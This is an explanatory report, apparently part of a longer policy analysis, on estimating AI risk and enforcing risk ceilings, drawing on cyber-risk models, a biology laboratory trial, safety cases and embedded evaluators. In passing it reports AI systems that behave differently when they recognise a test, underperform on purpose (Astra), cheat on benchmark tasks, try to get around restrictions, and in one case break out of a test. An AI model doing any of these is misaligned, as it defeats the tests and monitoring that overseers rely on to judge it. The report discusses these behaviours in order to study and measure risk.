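Offsetting by users would be easier to study than offsetting by developers. OpenAI now monitors every external use of Astra in which the model can operate tools. If the monitor pauses a task, ChatGPT may ask the user to review the action before continuing. Users who trust the monitor might give the agent broader permissions or stop checking its work, much as Munich taxi drivers paid less attention when they had antilock brakes. No published experiment appears to have tested whether better monitoring leads people to give AI agents more autonomy.

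A company could run a randomized trial by giving some users a stronger monitor, telling them about it, and counting how often users in each group approve actions without reading them. If 40 percent of users did so with the old monitor and 50 percent with the new one, a trial with about 400 people in each group would have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference.

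## How AI risk is estimated and how wide the errors are

Enforcing a risk ceiling, or telling whether a developer has offset a safety gain, requires estimating risk. The most detailed public estimates concern cyberattacks, because analysts can start from crimes that already happen. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) modelled nine kinds of attack, from an amateur's phishing emails to espionage by a leading state. They applied the approach of *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*. SaferAI, the non-profit that graded developers' frameworks, led the work.

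### From a scenario to a yearly loss

Murray and colleagues began by combining types of attacker, target and method into attack scenarios. They then dropped scenarios that were unrealistic, nearly identical to others or unlikely to change much with AI. In one remaining scenario, a gang of about ten criminals breaks into a medium-sized company through a flaw in its public-facing software, steals its data, encrypts its files and demands a ransom.

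For each scenario, the analysts estimate four quantities for a world without useful AI and multiply them:

yearly loss = gangs × attempts per gang × chance of success × damage per success

10 × 200 × 0.064 × $0.8 million ≈ $102 million

The analysts calculate the 6.4 percent chance of success by multiplying the chances of each step in the attack, since the attack fails if any step fails. They estimate each chance assuming the previous step succeeded. The gang has to get into the network, gain control of more of it, copy the data and encrypt the files, among other steps.

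Most of these inputs rest on chains of assumptions. To arrive at ten gangs, the team assumed that about 700 criminal groups rent ransomware from its makers and that about 200 of them are gangs of the right size. It then assumed that 40 percent of those gangs attack companies of the relevant size, that 40 percent of those both steal and encrypt data, and that 29 percent of those get in through a software flaw. Sources disagreed on the second 40 percent, and the team took its figure from a single website because that figure was the easiest to apply.

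The team estimates that there are between 1 and 40 gangs, each making between 75 and 500 attempts a year. Multiplying the two lowest values gives a total of 75 attempts a year, and multiplying the two highest gives 20,000.

Crime statistics at least allow a rough check of the calculation. If every ransomware criminal earned as much as it implies, ransoms worldwide would total about $600 million a year. An industry report put the 2024 total at $813 million.

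### Estimating what AI adds

To connect an AI system's test results to these quantities, Murray and colleagues used two benchmarks. Cybench is a set of 40 puzzles from hacking competitions, and BountyBench is a set of 40 real software flaws from programmes that pay outsiders to find them. They ranked the tasks by difficulty, then asked experts how each quantity would change if criminals had an AI system that could solve every task up to a given level.

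The team approached 43 security experts, and nine took part. Each expert gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lay between the lowest and highest. They discussed their answers in a workshop and then revised them. One scenario covered ten quantities at five levels of AI ability, so each expert had to provide 50 sets of numbers.

The experts differed much more over the number of gangs, the number of attempts and the damage than over probabilities, and these differences grew as the hypothetical AI became more capable. Probabilities may have varied less partly because they can't exceed 1, whereas the number of attacks has no such limit. One expert gave a value one third of the figure for a world without AI, apparently having overlooked that figure. Another gave the same answer for every level of AI ability. Experts whose answers were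 far from the group's average did not reliably give wider ranges, so a narrow range was not a good sign that an expert agreed with the group.

Collecting human estimates for all nine scenarios would have taken too long, so for the other eight the team prompted a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to play five security experts. The team also did this for the ransomware scenario, so that it could compare the simulated estimates with the human ones. The simulated experts' probabilities were within 6 percent of the human ones on average, but their other figures were up to 70 percent lower. The human experts' estimates of how much AI would raise the total risk were far higher, in some cases over ten times the simulated ones.

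### What the simulation produced

The team then ran a simulation like those in nuclear risk assessments, in which each draw took all its values from the same expert. The table gives the results of 100,000 draws from the simulated experts for the ransomware scenario with the AI of October 2025.

| Quantity | 5th percentile | Most likely | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gangs | 4 | 12 | 58 |
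| Attempts per gang per year | 71 | 215 | 588 |
| Recovery cost per successful attack | $0.28 million | $0.70 million | $1.84 million |
| Expected yearly loss from all attacks | $8.8 million | $103 million | $1.75 billion |

The top of the range for the yearly loss is about 200 times the bottom. The most likely value is close to the $102 million for a world without AI, but this doesn't mean that AI made no difference, because the two figures were calculated differently. The $102 million comes from multiplying best guesses together, while the most likely value is the peak of a lopsided distribution whose average is higher.

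Ranges this wide are normal when an estimate multiplies several uncertain numbers. Suppose each of four inputs could be three times too high or too low. If the errors are independent and roughly lognormal, the product could be too high or too low by a factor of about nine (3^√4). If the errors all go in the same direction, it could be off by a factor of 81 (3⁴).

In two of the nine scenarios, espionage by a state and ransomware against large companies, AI appeared to reduce the risk. The simulated experts thought that the tools of the time might mislead skilled attackers, which is possible. But part of the apparent reduction came from their ranges, which were narrower and more symmetrical than those in the original estimates and so lowered the average even where their best guess hardly changed.

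The results also can't be compared directly with a risk ceiling, because they give the average loss per year instead of the probability of a loss above a given size. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that decision-makers may prefer that probability and that their method handles rare, extreme losses poorly.

They also assume that criminals have full use of the AI and that defenders don't respond to it, so their result is closer to inherent risk than to residual risk. To estimate residual risk, an analyst would have to multiply that result by the chance that an attacker gets past the safeguards. The team suggests adding this factor later and advises against using its exact numbers for decisions yet.

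### Updating an estimate with new evidence

Murray and colleagues represented their scenarios as *Bayesian networks*, which are diagrams of linked probabilities. Each node represents an uncertain factor, such as the quality of an AI-written phishing email (a deceptive message sent to obtain passwords or money), and each arrow shows that one node affects another. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) proposes using larger networks of this kind to judge how close AI is to an intolerable level of cyber risk, and illustrates the idea with phishing.

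The main attraction is that analysts can revise the whole network when they learn something about one node. Suppose they believe there is a 30 percent chance that a new AI system can run phishing campaigns as well as an expert. It then passes a test that 90 percent of expert-level systems would pass, along with 20 percent of weaker ones. By Bayes' rule, the probability that it has expert ability becomes

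(0.3 × 0.9) / (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.2) ≈ 0.66

The next node might be the share of targets who click on a malicious link. Jackson and colleagues cite an experiment in which a fully automated system got 54 percent of targets to click, about the same as human experts, while traditional phishing got 12 percent. If expert-level systems achieve the 54 percent rate and weaker systems the 12 percent rate, the expected share of clicks rises from about 25 percent before the test to about 40 percent after it.

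When data are scarce, analysts can also count an expert's opinion as a certain number of observations. Suppose an expert puts an attack's success rate at 10 percent, and records then show 9 successes in 30 attempts. If the analysts count the opinion as 20 observations, the combined estimate is (2 + 9) / (20 + 30), or 22 percent. If they count it as 200, the estimate is about 13 percent. The choice of weight can therefore matter as much as the evidence.

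Such a network is hard to check because no dataset of intolerable AI disasters exists. Jackson and colleagues suggest partial checks. Experts can judge whether the network covers the important causes, and analysts can compare its results with other measures of risk and test whether it would have predicted recent incidents. One incident they could use is a 2025 espionage campaign in which, according to Anthropic, AI carried out 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work. The network's structure also needs regular review, since attackers may adopt methods that no node covers.

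Public data on phishing can mislead too. An industry group counted about 1.13 million phishing attacks in the second quarter of 2025, roughly four times as many as five years earlier. AI improved greatly over that period, but the count alone doesn't show how much of the increase AI caused. Jackson and colleagues also warn that industry reports may exaggerate threats to increase demand for security products.

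### A randomized trial in a biology laboratory

An experiment can measure AI's effect more directly than a panel of experts can. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience and randomly assigned 77 to use language models as well as the internet. The other 76 could use the internet but not language models. The participants worked alone for up to 39 four-hour sessions between June and August 2025.

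The participants attempted five tasks that together resemble the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus was a harmless one that researchers use to carry genes into cells. The staff gave safety training but no technical guidance, and the participants had to choose their own materials from a long inventory. Those with language models could use the best systems from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group each sample came from.

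Before the trial, the researchers chose completion of the three central tasks as their main measure. Four of the 77 people with language models (5.2 percent) completed them, compared with five of the 76 without (6.6 percent). This difference could easily be due to chance. The language-model group did better at growing cells, where 68.8 percent succeeded compared with 55.3 percent, though this difference just missed statistical significance. The group also got further through the procedures, with more people completing 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked.

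So few people finished that the trial could have missed a substantial effect. The researchers had planned for success rates of 18.8 percent without language models and 40.4 percent with them. At the rates they observed, the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

They therefore pooled the results of all five tasks in a statistical model, an analysis they had not planned. They estimated that language models multiply the success rate on a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95 percent interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The estimated probability that the true ratio is above 1 was 85.5 percent.

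The participants' experience suggests why the effect was modest. Language models gave usable step-by-step instructions for growing cells but often got DNA sequences and materials wrong, and novices may not have known enough to notice the errors. Both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource, perhaps because laboratory skills are easier to learn by watching. Participants who used the language models more did not do better.

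### From a laboratory task to an attack

Suppose attackers make ten attempts a year to produce a biological weapon, each with a 1 percent chance of success. The expected number of successes is 10 × 0.01, or 0.10 a year. Applying the ratio from the trial gives the following results.

| Ratio from the trial | Expected successes a year | Change from 0.10 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.74 (bottom of the interval) | 0.074 | −0.026 |
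| 1.42 (central estimate) | 0.142 | +0.04 |
| 2.62 (top of the interval) | 0.262 | +0.162 |

AI is more likely to raise an attacker's chance of success than to lower it, but bad advice could lower it by wasting the attacker's time. The interval covers only the uncertainty about the ratio. If the 1 percent could equally be 0.1 or 10 percent, the central estimate of the increase could be anywhere from about 0.004 to 0.4.

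The calculation also applies a ratio for one task to a whole attack. For example, an attack with five stages, each with a 40 percent chance of success, succeeds about 1 percent of the time. If AI multiplied the chance at every stage by 1.42, the attack would succeed 5.9 percent of the time, almost six times as often. It would succeed 0.2 percent of the time at the bottom of the ratio's interval and every time at the top. With ten attempts a year, the expected number of successes would range from 0.02 to 10 a year.

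That range is probably too extreme, because AI is unlikely to help equally at every stage. It might help a great deal with some stages and leave the attacker stuck at another. The trial also showed little sign of such compounding. The estimated ratio for the three central tasks together was 1.32, whereas 1.42 cubed is about 2.9.

Hong and colleagues also left out stages that a real attacker would face, such as obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory. The participants did each task separately, without having to combine them into one project. Real attackers may also have more training than the participants, or more than eight weeks to work. The researchers caution against treating their results as an estimate of the worst case.

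The trial also can't measure how many people would try. If access to AI led twice as many people to try, expected successes would double even if AI didn't improve anyone's chances. No comparable laboratory trial appears to have reported results for the more capable AI systems released in 2026.

### Errors in the measure of capability

These methods also need an accurate measure of what an AI system can do. The non-profit METR estimates a system's *time horizon*, which is the length of task the system completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. In June 2026, METR's estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol ranged from 11.3 hours to more than 270 hours, depending on how METR scored the tasks on which the system cheated.

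The higher figure is about 24 times the lower one, although both describe the same system. Counting a cheated task as a failure makes sense when testing whether the system can do the work honestly. But a system that cheats by exploiting a weakness in the test has shown a skill useful for hacking, so the lower figure could be misleading for cyber risk. A risk estimate could change greatly depending on which figure an analyst used, even if experts agreed about attackers and damage.

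Ziosi and colleagues point out that a frontier system's capabilities depend on its prompts, tools and surrounding software, so a score holds only for the setup tested. Murray and colleagues' ranking of tasks adds another error, because the order of difficulty may differ between AI systems. A system that fails a task ranked as easy but solves one ranked as hard has no obvious place on a single scale of difficulty.

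The error can be larger if an AI system recognises when it is being tested. Suppose a system breaks safety rules in 1 of every 1,000 real tasks, but recognises nine tenths of the tests and breaks no rules in those. Testers would see violations in only 1 of every 10,000 tests. After 100,000 tests they would have found about ten, which gives a 95 percent interval of roughly 1 in 21,000 to 1 in 5,400. More tests would narrow the interval around 1 in 10,000, although the true rate is 1 in 1,000.

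Tests of ability have the same problem if a system deliberately does badly. Astra could do this undetected when instructed to, so a low score from it is weaker evidence of low ability than the same score from a system that couldn't hide its skill.

### Loss of control and expert forecasts

For cybercrime, analysts can count attacks, ransom payments and repair costs, even if the counts are incomplete. They have much less data on loss of control, in which an AI system acts against its operators' wishes and they can't stop it. The incidents of 2026, such as the attack on Hugging Face, provide some evidence about how often AI agents exceed their instructions, but not about how often a small incident would turn into a catastrophe.

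If an AI system tried to get around restrictions in 1 of every 10,000 responses, the upper limit of what Anthropic found for Claude Opus 5, a million responses a day would include 36,500 attempts a year. The yearly risk of catastrophe would be about 0.4 percent if each attempt had a 1 in 10 million chance of leading to one, but about 1 in 270,000 if that chance were 1 in 10 billion. Nobody has data that could distinguish these two cases, and by the 3/T rule even decades without a catastrophe would be consistent with a yearly risk of several percent.

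Estimates of AI risk are mostly judgement. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which specialists and superforecasters (people with an exceptional record of predicting events) made forecasts and debated them over several months. The median AI specialist put the probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3 percent, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38 percent. For an AI catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity, the figures were 12 percent and about 2 percent. The debate did little to narrow the gap between the two groups' forecasts.

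AI Impacts, a research group, surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in 2023. Depending on the wording of the question, between 38 and 51 percent gave at least a 10 percent chance to an outcome as bad as human extinction. Researchers who worry about AI may have been more willing to answer, and expertise in building AI systems does not necessarily make someone good at forecasting their effects on society.

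A regulator could not easily apply such forecasts to a single product, because they cover every AI system in the world over many decades and don't show how much of the risk would come from one developer or one release. The specialists' 3 percent is about 0.04 percent a year if spread evenly over the 78 years from 2022 to 2100, but most of the risk could fall within a few of those years.

Forecasts about nearer events are easier to check. Experts and superforecasters predicted that 12 percent of the internet group and 27 percent of the language-model group in Hong and colleagues' trial would complete the central tasks. The actual figures were 6.6 and 5.2 percent. The forecasters overestimated both how many people would succeed and how much language models would help. This is a reason not to rely on a panel's judgement when an experiment is possible, though one miss does not show that experts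 generally overstate AI risk.

### What could improve the estimates

*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman et al., September 2026) reports on a workshop with 22 experts in AI safety, cybersecurity, risk modelling and governance. The paper found no agreement on which risk modelling methods are best. This matters for the EU code of practice, which requires "state of the art" risk modelling without defining the term. The paper focuses on cyberattacks, on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks, and on some kinds of loss of control.

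The methods engineers developed for nuclear plants assume that analysts can identify most failures in advance. This is harder for an AI system that works in many settings and can make mistakes that look like correct answers. The workshop paper describes one adaptation, which examines a system's abilities, knowledge and access to tools one by one and traces how each could contribute to harm. It produces bands of risk with written assumptions because failure records are too sparse for precise probabilities.

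The paper also compares the two approaches used for cyber risk. Estimating separate scenarios, as Murray and colleagues did, gives a concrete loss for each but leaves gaps between scenarios. A larger Bayesian network can show how causes interact and can take in new evidence, but it needs many more probabilities, which experts find hard to estimate well.

Some of the remaining problems come from missing data, which more incident reports and trials could supply. Others come from conceptual disagreements that more data won't settle, such as what a risk model should include and how to judge its quality. A third group is institutional, including who should build the models, who should check them and how much developers should disclose.

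Jackson and colleagues think progress depends on combining the calculations with independent evaluation, disclosing information in tiers, and setting up institutions that can keep the models up to date. With tiered disclosure, a developer could give a regulator details of a dangerous weakness and publish only a summary. Independent evaluators could repeat a developer's tests and challenge its assumptions. These measures could reduce errors that come from poor tests, outdated information or a developer's interest in a low result, though they would not supply a history of catastrophes.

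### Whether rough estimates help

Murray and colleagues argue that publishing explicit numbers lets experts see where they disagree. In the ransomware calculation, an expert who thinks that 80 percent of the relevant gangs both steal and encrypt data, rather than 40 percent, can change that input and see the estimated yearly loss roughly double. Experts can't do this with a developer's statement that a risk is "low". Explicit calculations also show which input contributes most to the uncertainty, and therefore which experiment or dataset would be most useful.

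Rough estimates can also be more reliable for comparing two options than for measuring the risk of either one. Suppose one filter lets through 2 percent of dangerous requests and another lets through 4 percent, and both face the same attackers. The second leaves twice the risk whether there are ten attackers or a thousand, so an analyst can recommend the first without knowing the total risk.

Critics of quantitative estimates also have good reasons for concern. A precise figure can circulate without its range or assumptions, as the summary of the nuclear industry's *Reactor Safety Study* did. Experts who review a finished calculation may stay close to its numbers, a bias that Murray and colleagues acknowledge in their own reviews. A developer that wants a low result can often get one without saying anything false. For example, it could assume 1 gang instead of 10, which is within the published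 range and cuts the estimated loss by 90%.

The calculations are weakest for new kinds of attack. If nobody has ever attempted a particular kind of attack, the number of attempts without AI is zero, and multiplying zero by any uplift gives zero. Murray and colleagues say that estimating the risk from such an attack would require a different method. If it were left out, the total would look complete but omit the danger that AI might newly create.

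For now, these estimates are more useful for choosing between safeguards and finding weak assumptions than for certifying that a system's total risk is below a given number. A ceiling requires an estimate of total risk, which includes the uncertainty about attackers, attempts and damage that cancels out in a comparison between safeguards.

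## Enforcing a limit when the estimate is uncertain

Suppose a regulator limits the chance that a model causes a catastrophe to 0.1% a year. The analysts' middle estimate of the model's residual risk is 0.03%, and they are 90 percent confident that the true figure lies between 0.003% and 0.3%. Their uncertainty is lognormal, so the true risk is as likely to be more than ten times the middle estimate as less than a tenth of it. Whether the developer may release the model depends on which figure from this distribution the regulator compares with the 0.1% limit.

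### Which figure has to pass

The middle estimate is the median, and it passes. The mean is about 2.7 times the median, as in the nuclear example with an equally wide range, which puts it at about 0.08%. The chance that the true risk exceeds the ceiling is

1 − Φ(ln(0.1 / 0.03) / σ) ≈ 0.19

or about one in five. Φ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a given point, and σ is again about 1.4.

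| Figure that may not exceed 0.1% | Value in the example | Result | Highest median that would pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 0.03% | Release | 0.1% |
| Mean | 0.08% | Release | About 0.04% |
| 95th percentile | 0.3% | No release | 0.01% |

The last column assumes the uncertainty stays as wide as in the example. The ceiling is 0.1% in every row, but a developer has to get its median estimate ten times lower under the 95th-percentile rule than under the median rule.

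Choosing between these figures is a policy decision, because it determines who bears the consequences if the estimate is wrong. A regulator that wants to limit the expected number of catastrophes would use the mean, as the NRC does for reactors. The mean is the chance of a catastrophe in the coming year, given everything the analysts know. But it depends heavily on the top of the range, where the evidence is weakest. If the analysts had widened their range from a factor of 10 on either side of the median to a factor of 13, the mean would have crossed the ceiling with the same median.

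A median rule does not account for the upper tail. It would allow a model with a median risk estimate of exactly 0.1%, even though the true risk has an even chance of exceeding the ceiling and the mean estimate is about 0.27%. A 95th-percentile rule protects the public against underestimates, but it would block the model in the example even though its risk has a four in five chance of being within the limit.

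The developer could satisfy the 95th-percentile rule by cutting the risk by two thirds or by gathering better evidence. If the new evidence lowered the top of the range from 0.3% to 0.1% without changing the median, the model would pass with the same safeguards. Under this rule, a developer benefits from learning more about its model, but also from claiming more confidence than it has. The EU code leaves much of this choice to providers.

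### The case for and against deciding by estimated risk

Koessler and colleagues set out the arguments in 2024. A limit on estimated risk concerns harm to society directly, so it doesn't restrict a harmless model merely because the model took a lot of computing power to train. It can also use the same unit for different dangers. Capability thresholds chosen separately for hacking and biology might permit ten times as much risk from one as from the other without anyone noticing. (They concede that a company could fix this by estimating the risks, without setting a limit.)

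A limit also forces a company to act on its estimates. If the company sets the limit before it sees the estimates, its managers can't decide afterwards that whatever risk they found is acceptable. Because a limit doesn't prescribe particular safeguards, developers have a reason to look for cheaper and better ones.

Koessler and colleagues say the main argument against risk limits is that AI risk is extremely hard to estimate, because data is lacking and researchers poorly understand why AI systems fail. Another objection is that a developer can't foresee everything people will do with a general-purpose technology, and shouldn't have to answer for all of it. Koessler and colleagues reply that the same problem arises in tort and criminal law, and that regulators can specify which effects count. They think limits are most justified where a single event could cause large-scale harm and no company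 further down the supply chain could be held accountable.

Someone also has to decide how much risk is acceptable, which means putting a value on lives and on future generations. Shipping regulators borrowed a ratio of risk to benefit from aviation and used company revenue to measure the benefit. For AI, revenue would miss much of the value of scientific advances, which may never appear in a developer's accounts. Participants at an expert meeting described in the OECD's *Insights from the AI Action Summit* warned that a precise probability can hide such value judgements. But developers already make these judgements whenever they release a model, usually without stating them.

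Koessler and colleagues concluded that companies should set risk limits and use them to help choose capability thresholds, but rely mainly on the capability thresholds for decisions. Until risk estimates improve, risk limits should inform decisions but not determine them. For example, a company that exceeded a limit might have to notify its board or the regulator, which could have a veto, or have outsiders run further tests. A company might also keep a capability threshold that its risk estimates suggest is too lax, if it had good reason to distrust the estimates or if the capability brought large benefits. However, this flexibility lets managers explain away an inconvenient result, which a limit set in advance should prevent.

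Estimation has improved since 2024. Researchers have published detailed models of cyber risk and a randomized trial in a biology laboratory. But the estimated yearly loss in the ransomware scenario still spanned a factor of about 200, twice the range in the example, even though ransomware attacks have been recorded for years. Loss of control has no comparable record. At the OECD meeting, some participants objected that the nuclear industry was also young when people began discussing numerical limits for it. That is a good reason to start estimating, but the American nuclear regulator decided in 1990 that its estimates were too uncertain for binding limits.

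The advice therefore still holds for most decisions about total risk, but it is less convincing when the whole range lies on one side of the ceiling. If the analysts' range ran from 0.2% to 20%, all above the ceiling, their uncertainty would be no reason to allow the release, and it could be reasonable to base the decision on the ceiling.

### How a developer can lower its estimate

A developer whose risk estimate is just above a ceiling can get its model released by lowering the estimate, which is usually easier than lowering the risk. Suppose the estimate in the example is the product of five inputs, such as the number of attackers and their chance of success at each stage. Reducing any one input by a fifth could look reasonable, but reducing all five cuts the product by two thirds (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). The 95th percentile drops from 0.3% to just under 0.1%, and the model passes.

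The temptation is strongest when a release date is near. Frenkel, Volz and Freedman, in *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security*, reported that months before the Hugging Face attack, two OpenAI employees told top executives they feared the company was not monitoring its newest models properly during testing, and the executives ignored them. California sued OpenAI in November 2026, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, alleging that the company's culture puts growth and rapid development ahead of safety. A court has yet to rule on that claim.

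One remedy is to divide the estimate among several experts. Koessler and colleagues suggest asking different people about each stage of a biological attack, which are conceiving it, acquiring materials, and growing, preparing and releasing the agent. An expert who sees only one stage can't easily adjust the answer to reach a desired total. But if all five experts are slightly too optimistic, their errors still multiply when the estimates are combined.

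Dividing the work can also hide connections between the stages. Suppose half of all attackers are skilled and have a 90 percent chance of passing each of five stages, while the other half have a 10 percent chance at each. Experts asked about the average attacker would each answer 50 percent, and multiplying their five answers would give about 3 percent. The true average chance of passing all five is almost 30 percent, because a skilled attacker tends to succeed at every stage. To avoid this error, each expert has to estimate the chance for attackers who have already completed the earlier stages.

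Outsiders can also check the developer's estimate. To review a section of Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report, METR read five passages missing from the public version, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. METR then expected Anthropic to revise the public report to reflect the changes anticipated in its updated review. Koessler and colleagues think regulators may even need to produce their own estimates.

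The burden of proof matters most when evidence is thin. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) argues that developers should be able to explain why they think their systems are safe enough to develop or deploy. In the example, the chance that the risk exceeds the ceiling is one in five. A regulator that had to show the risk probably exceeds the ceiling would fail, and so would a developer that had to show with 95 percent confidence that the risk is below it. The same evidence therefore leads to a release if the burden is on the regulator and to a ban if it is on the developer. Anthropic's draft federal bill would put the burden on the government.

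Publishing the assumptions makes small distortions easier to find, since a reader can see that all five inputs are a fifth below the usual figures. However, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) points out that some of the relevant information could help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive, such as details of computing power and training. Anthropic's answer is to show this information to outside evaluators and have them publish their conclusions.

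### Safety cases before training

A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated setting. Safety-critical industries have long used safety cases, as Feakins, Habli and Morgan note in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026). To show that a model complies with a ceiling, a safety case would have to contain the risk estimate, the evidence for each input and the reasons for thinking no important danger was left out. It can also cover matters that can't be quantified.

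OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, proposed that developers be required to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" because new behaviour at each level of capability makes it hard to assess AI as rigorously as aircraft or reactors.

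The argument would cover how the developer trains the model to behave, contains it, and monitors it. 卜淑情, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, describes the review that follows. A colleague looks for weaknesses in the argument and writes a dissenting report with an independent view of the risk, and the training team must respond. The case then goes to senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, each of whom can veto the run. If a new security flaw might invalidate the argument, a plan to pause all affected runs takes effect immediately. A run also pauses automatically if nobody responds in time to a high-priority alert.

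These rules give specific people the power to stop a run, which many company frameworks leave vague. But those people are OpenAI executives, who are also responsible for the company's progress, and the guidelines as reported don't state how much risk should lead them to stop a run. The proposal covers only reinforcement learning, not the use of finished models inside or outside the company, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. By November, OpenAI had introduced safety cases into its process. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, thezvi wasn't sure the proposal would be enough, but thought that fully implementing it would put OpenAI far ahead of existing practice.

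### Evaluators inside the companies

Outsiders can test a safety case only if they can see the evidence behind it. Apollo Research (2026), which evaluates AI models, warned in May that without deeper access, governments and outside evaluators might soon struggle to verify claims about loss of control. Developers had already begun to widen access. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR examine their most capable internal models for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*.

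On 15 October Anthropic gave six METR employees access similar to its own staff's. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that they have company laptops, office space and internal tools broadly comparable to those of Anthropic's risk assessment teams. METR can publish its findings on risks, incidents and safety practices without asking permission. Anthropic may request redactions only in narrow categories, such as customer data, legally privileged material and some details of model architecture. METR may then tell readers what kind of information was removed and whether it agrees.

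METR is the only evaluator with this much freedom. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* describes two lower tiers. In the lowest, evaluators such as the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio carry out narrow reviews and need Anthropic's permission to publish. Anthropic compares the top tier to the inspectors whom regulators station permanently in large banks, but a bank inspector works for an authority that can order the bank to change its practices. The reported terms do not give METR the power to halt a training run or block a release.

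Altman promised employee-level access at OpenAI too, but the pilot the company announced on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* is narrower. METR will look for misaligned behaviour in the company's largest reinforcement learning run so far. Apollo Research will spend four months assessing whether models could work covertly against their developers. Transluce has six weeks to review OpenAI's alignment tests, and Goodfire will study models' internal workings, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers.

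NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) described a gap between what OpenAI promised and what its pilot provides. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, complained in the report that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal messages and that only two groups seem free to talk to employees. Apollo has to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with anyone who isn't on an approved list, and it can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

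In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi points out that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments. This is the most serious gap for enforcement. An evaluator who checked this could at least report a breach to a regulator with the power to act, such as the EU's AI Office.

Evaluators also need enough time and people. The three outside researchers who investigated the Hugging Face attack had a total of six days at OpenAI, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). They had so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's. If a regulator required an independent estimate for every frontier release, it would soon overload the few qualified groups.

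### What an inspector can check

The strength of a safeguard is easier to measure than a total risk. If an inspector tries 300 dangerous requests, chosen at random from a large collection, and a filter stops them all, the inspector can be 95 percent confident that the filter lets through fewer than 1 percent of the requests in that collection. Lowering that figure to 0.1 percent takes about 3,000 requests. Testing that many might take days, whereas confirming a risk of 0.1 percent a year from the operating record would take 3,000 years.

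Several of OpenAI's proposed training safeguards are similarly easy to inspect. An inspector could set off a test alert to see whether the run pauses, or try to alter the records of agents' actions, which OpenAI wants to make impossible to change.

A passed test can go out of date, however. Suppose attackers find serious new ways around a filter at random times, once every three months on average. The chance that they have found none since the last test is then 72 percent after one month but only 14 percent after six. In its governance framework, OpenAI commits to reassess at least every six months whether to update the reports on its most capable models, according to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*. It must also revise a report if further training changes a model's abilities or new connections to other software increase the risk. An inspector would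 need to repeat the filter test more often than twice a year, or require continuous testing.

Tests also miss dangers that nobody thought to include. A filter that blocks every dangerous request from users won't stop an AI agent that breaks out of a test by itself, as OpenAI's did in July. A safeguard can also pass every test and then not be running where it is needed, as happened for eleven months with Anthropic's contractors.

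### Combining a ceiling with safeguards

As in the virus example, a regulator can use a ceiling to decide how strong the safeguards must be, and then inspect only the safeguards. If the 95th percentile has to meet the ceiling, the required strength depends on the uncertainty as well as on the middle estimate. Suppose the safeguards behind the 0.03% estimate remove 90 percent of the inherent risk. To lower the 95th percentile from 0.3% to 0.1%, they must let through a third as much risk, so the regulator would require them to remove about 97 percent.

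This approach lets experts argue about the uncertain estimate once, in public, instead of before every release. However, any mistake in that estimate affects every developer's requirement. The requirement also has to be updated as attackers and models change. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to set up a joint standards body by early 2027, which could do this work. But a body run by developers would have the same incentive to underestimate risk as individual developers, so someone else should set the ceiling.

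Adding a minimum safeguard requirement to a risk ceiling limits the damage from underestimating risk. Suppose a developer estimates its model's inherent risk at 0.3% when it is really 3%. If the only rule is a ceiling of 0.1%, the developer needs safeguards that remove just two thirds of the risk, and the true residual risk is 1%. If the rules also require safeguards that remove at least 95% of the risk, the true residual risk is at most 0.15%, which may still be over the ceiling but is almost seven times lower than 1%. Aviation's ban on designs in which a single failure could be catastrophic works in much the same way.

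The ceiling in turn covers a weakness of the safeguard minimum, which allows any model, however dangerous, if its safeguards are good enough. The two rules work best together if they depend on different evidence, because an error in a test used to estimate both inherent risk and safeguard strength can make both rules fail.

A ceiling could also fall on a fixed schedule, like the EU's emissions cap. But a ceiling that falls by 10 percent a year takes almost seven years to halve, and the range in the example spans a factor of 100, so a regulator comparing two independent estimates couldn't tell whether the risk had fallen by 10 percent. The regulator could instead require developers to show a 10 percent reduction from the previous year using the same assumptions about attackers, so that most of the uncertainty cancels out. The regulator would still have to update those assumptions periodically,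 or the calculation would leave out a growing number of attackers.

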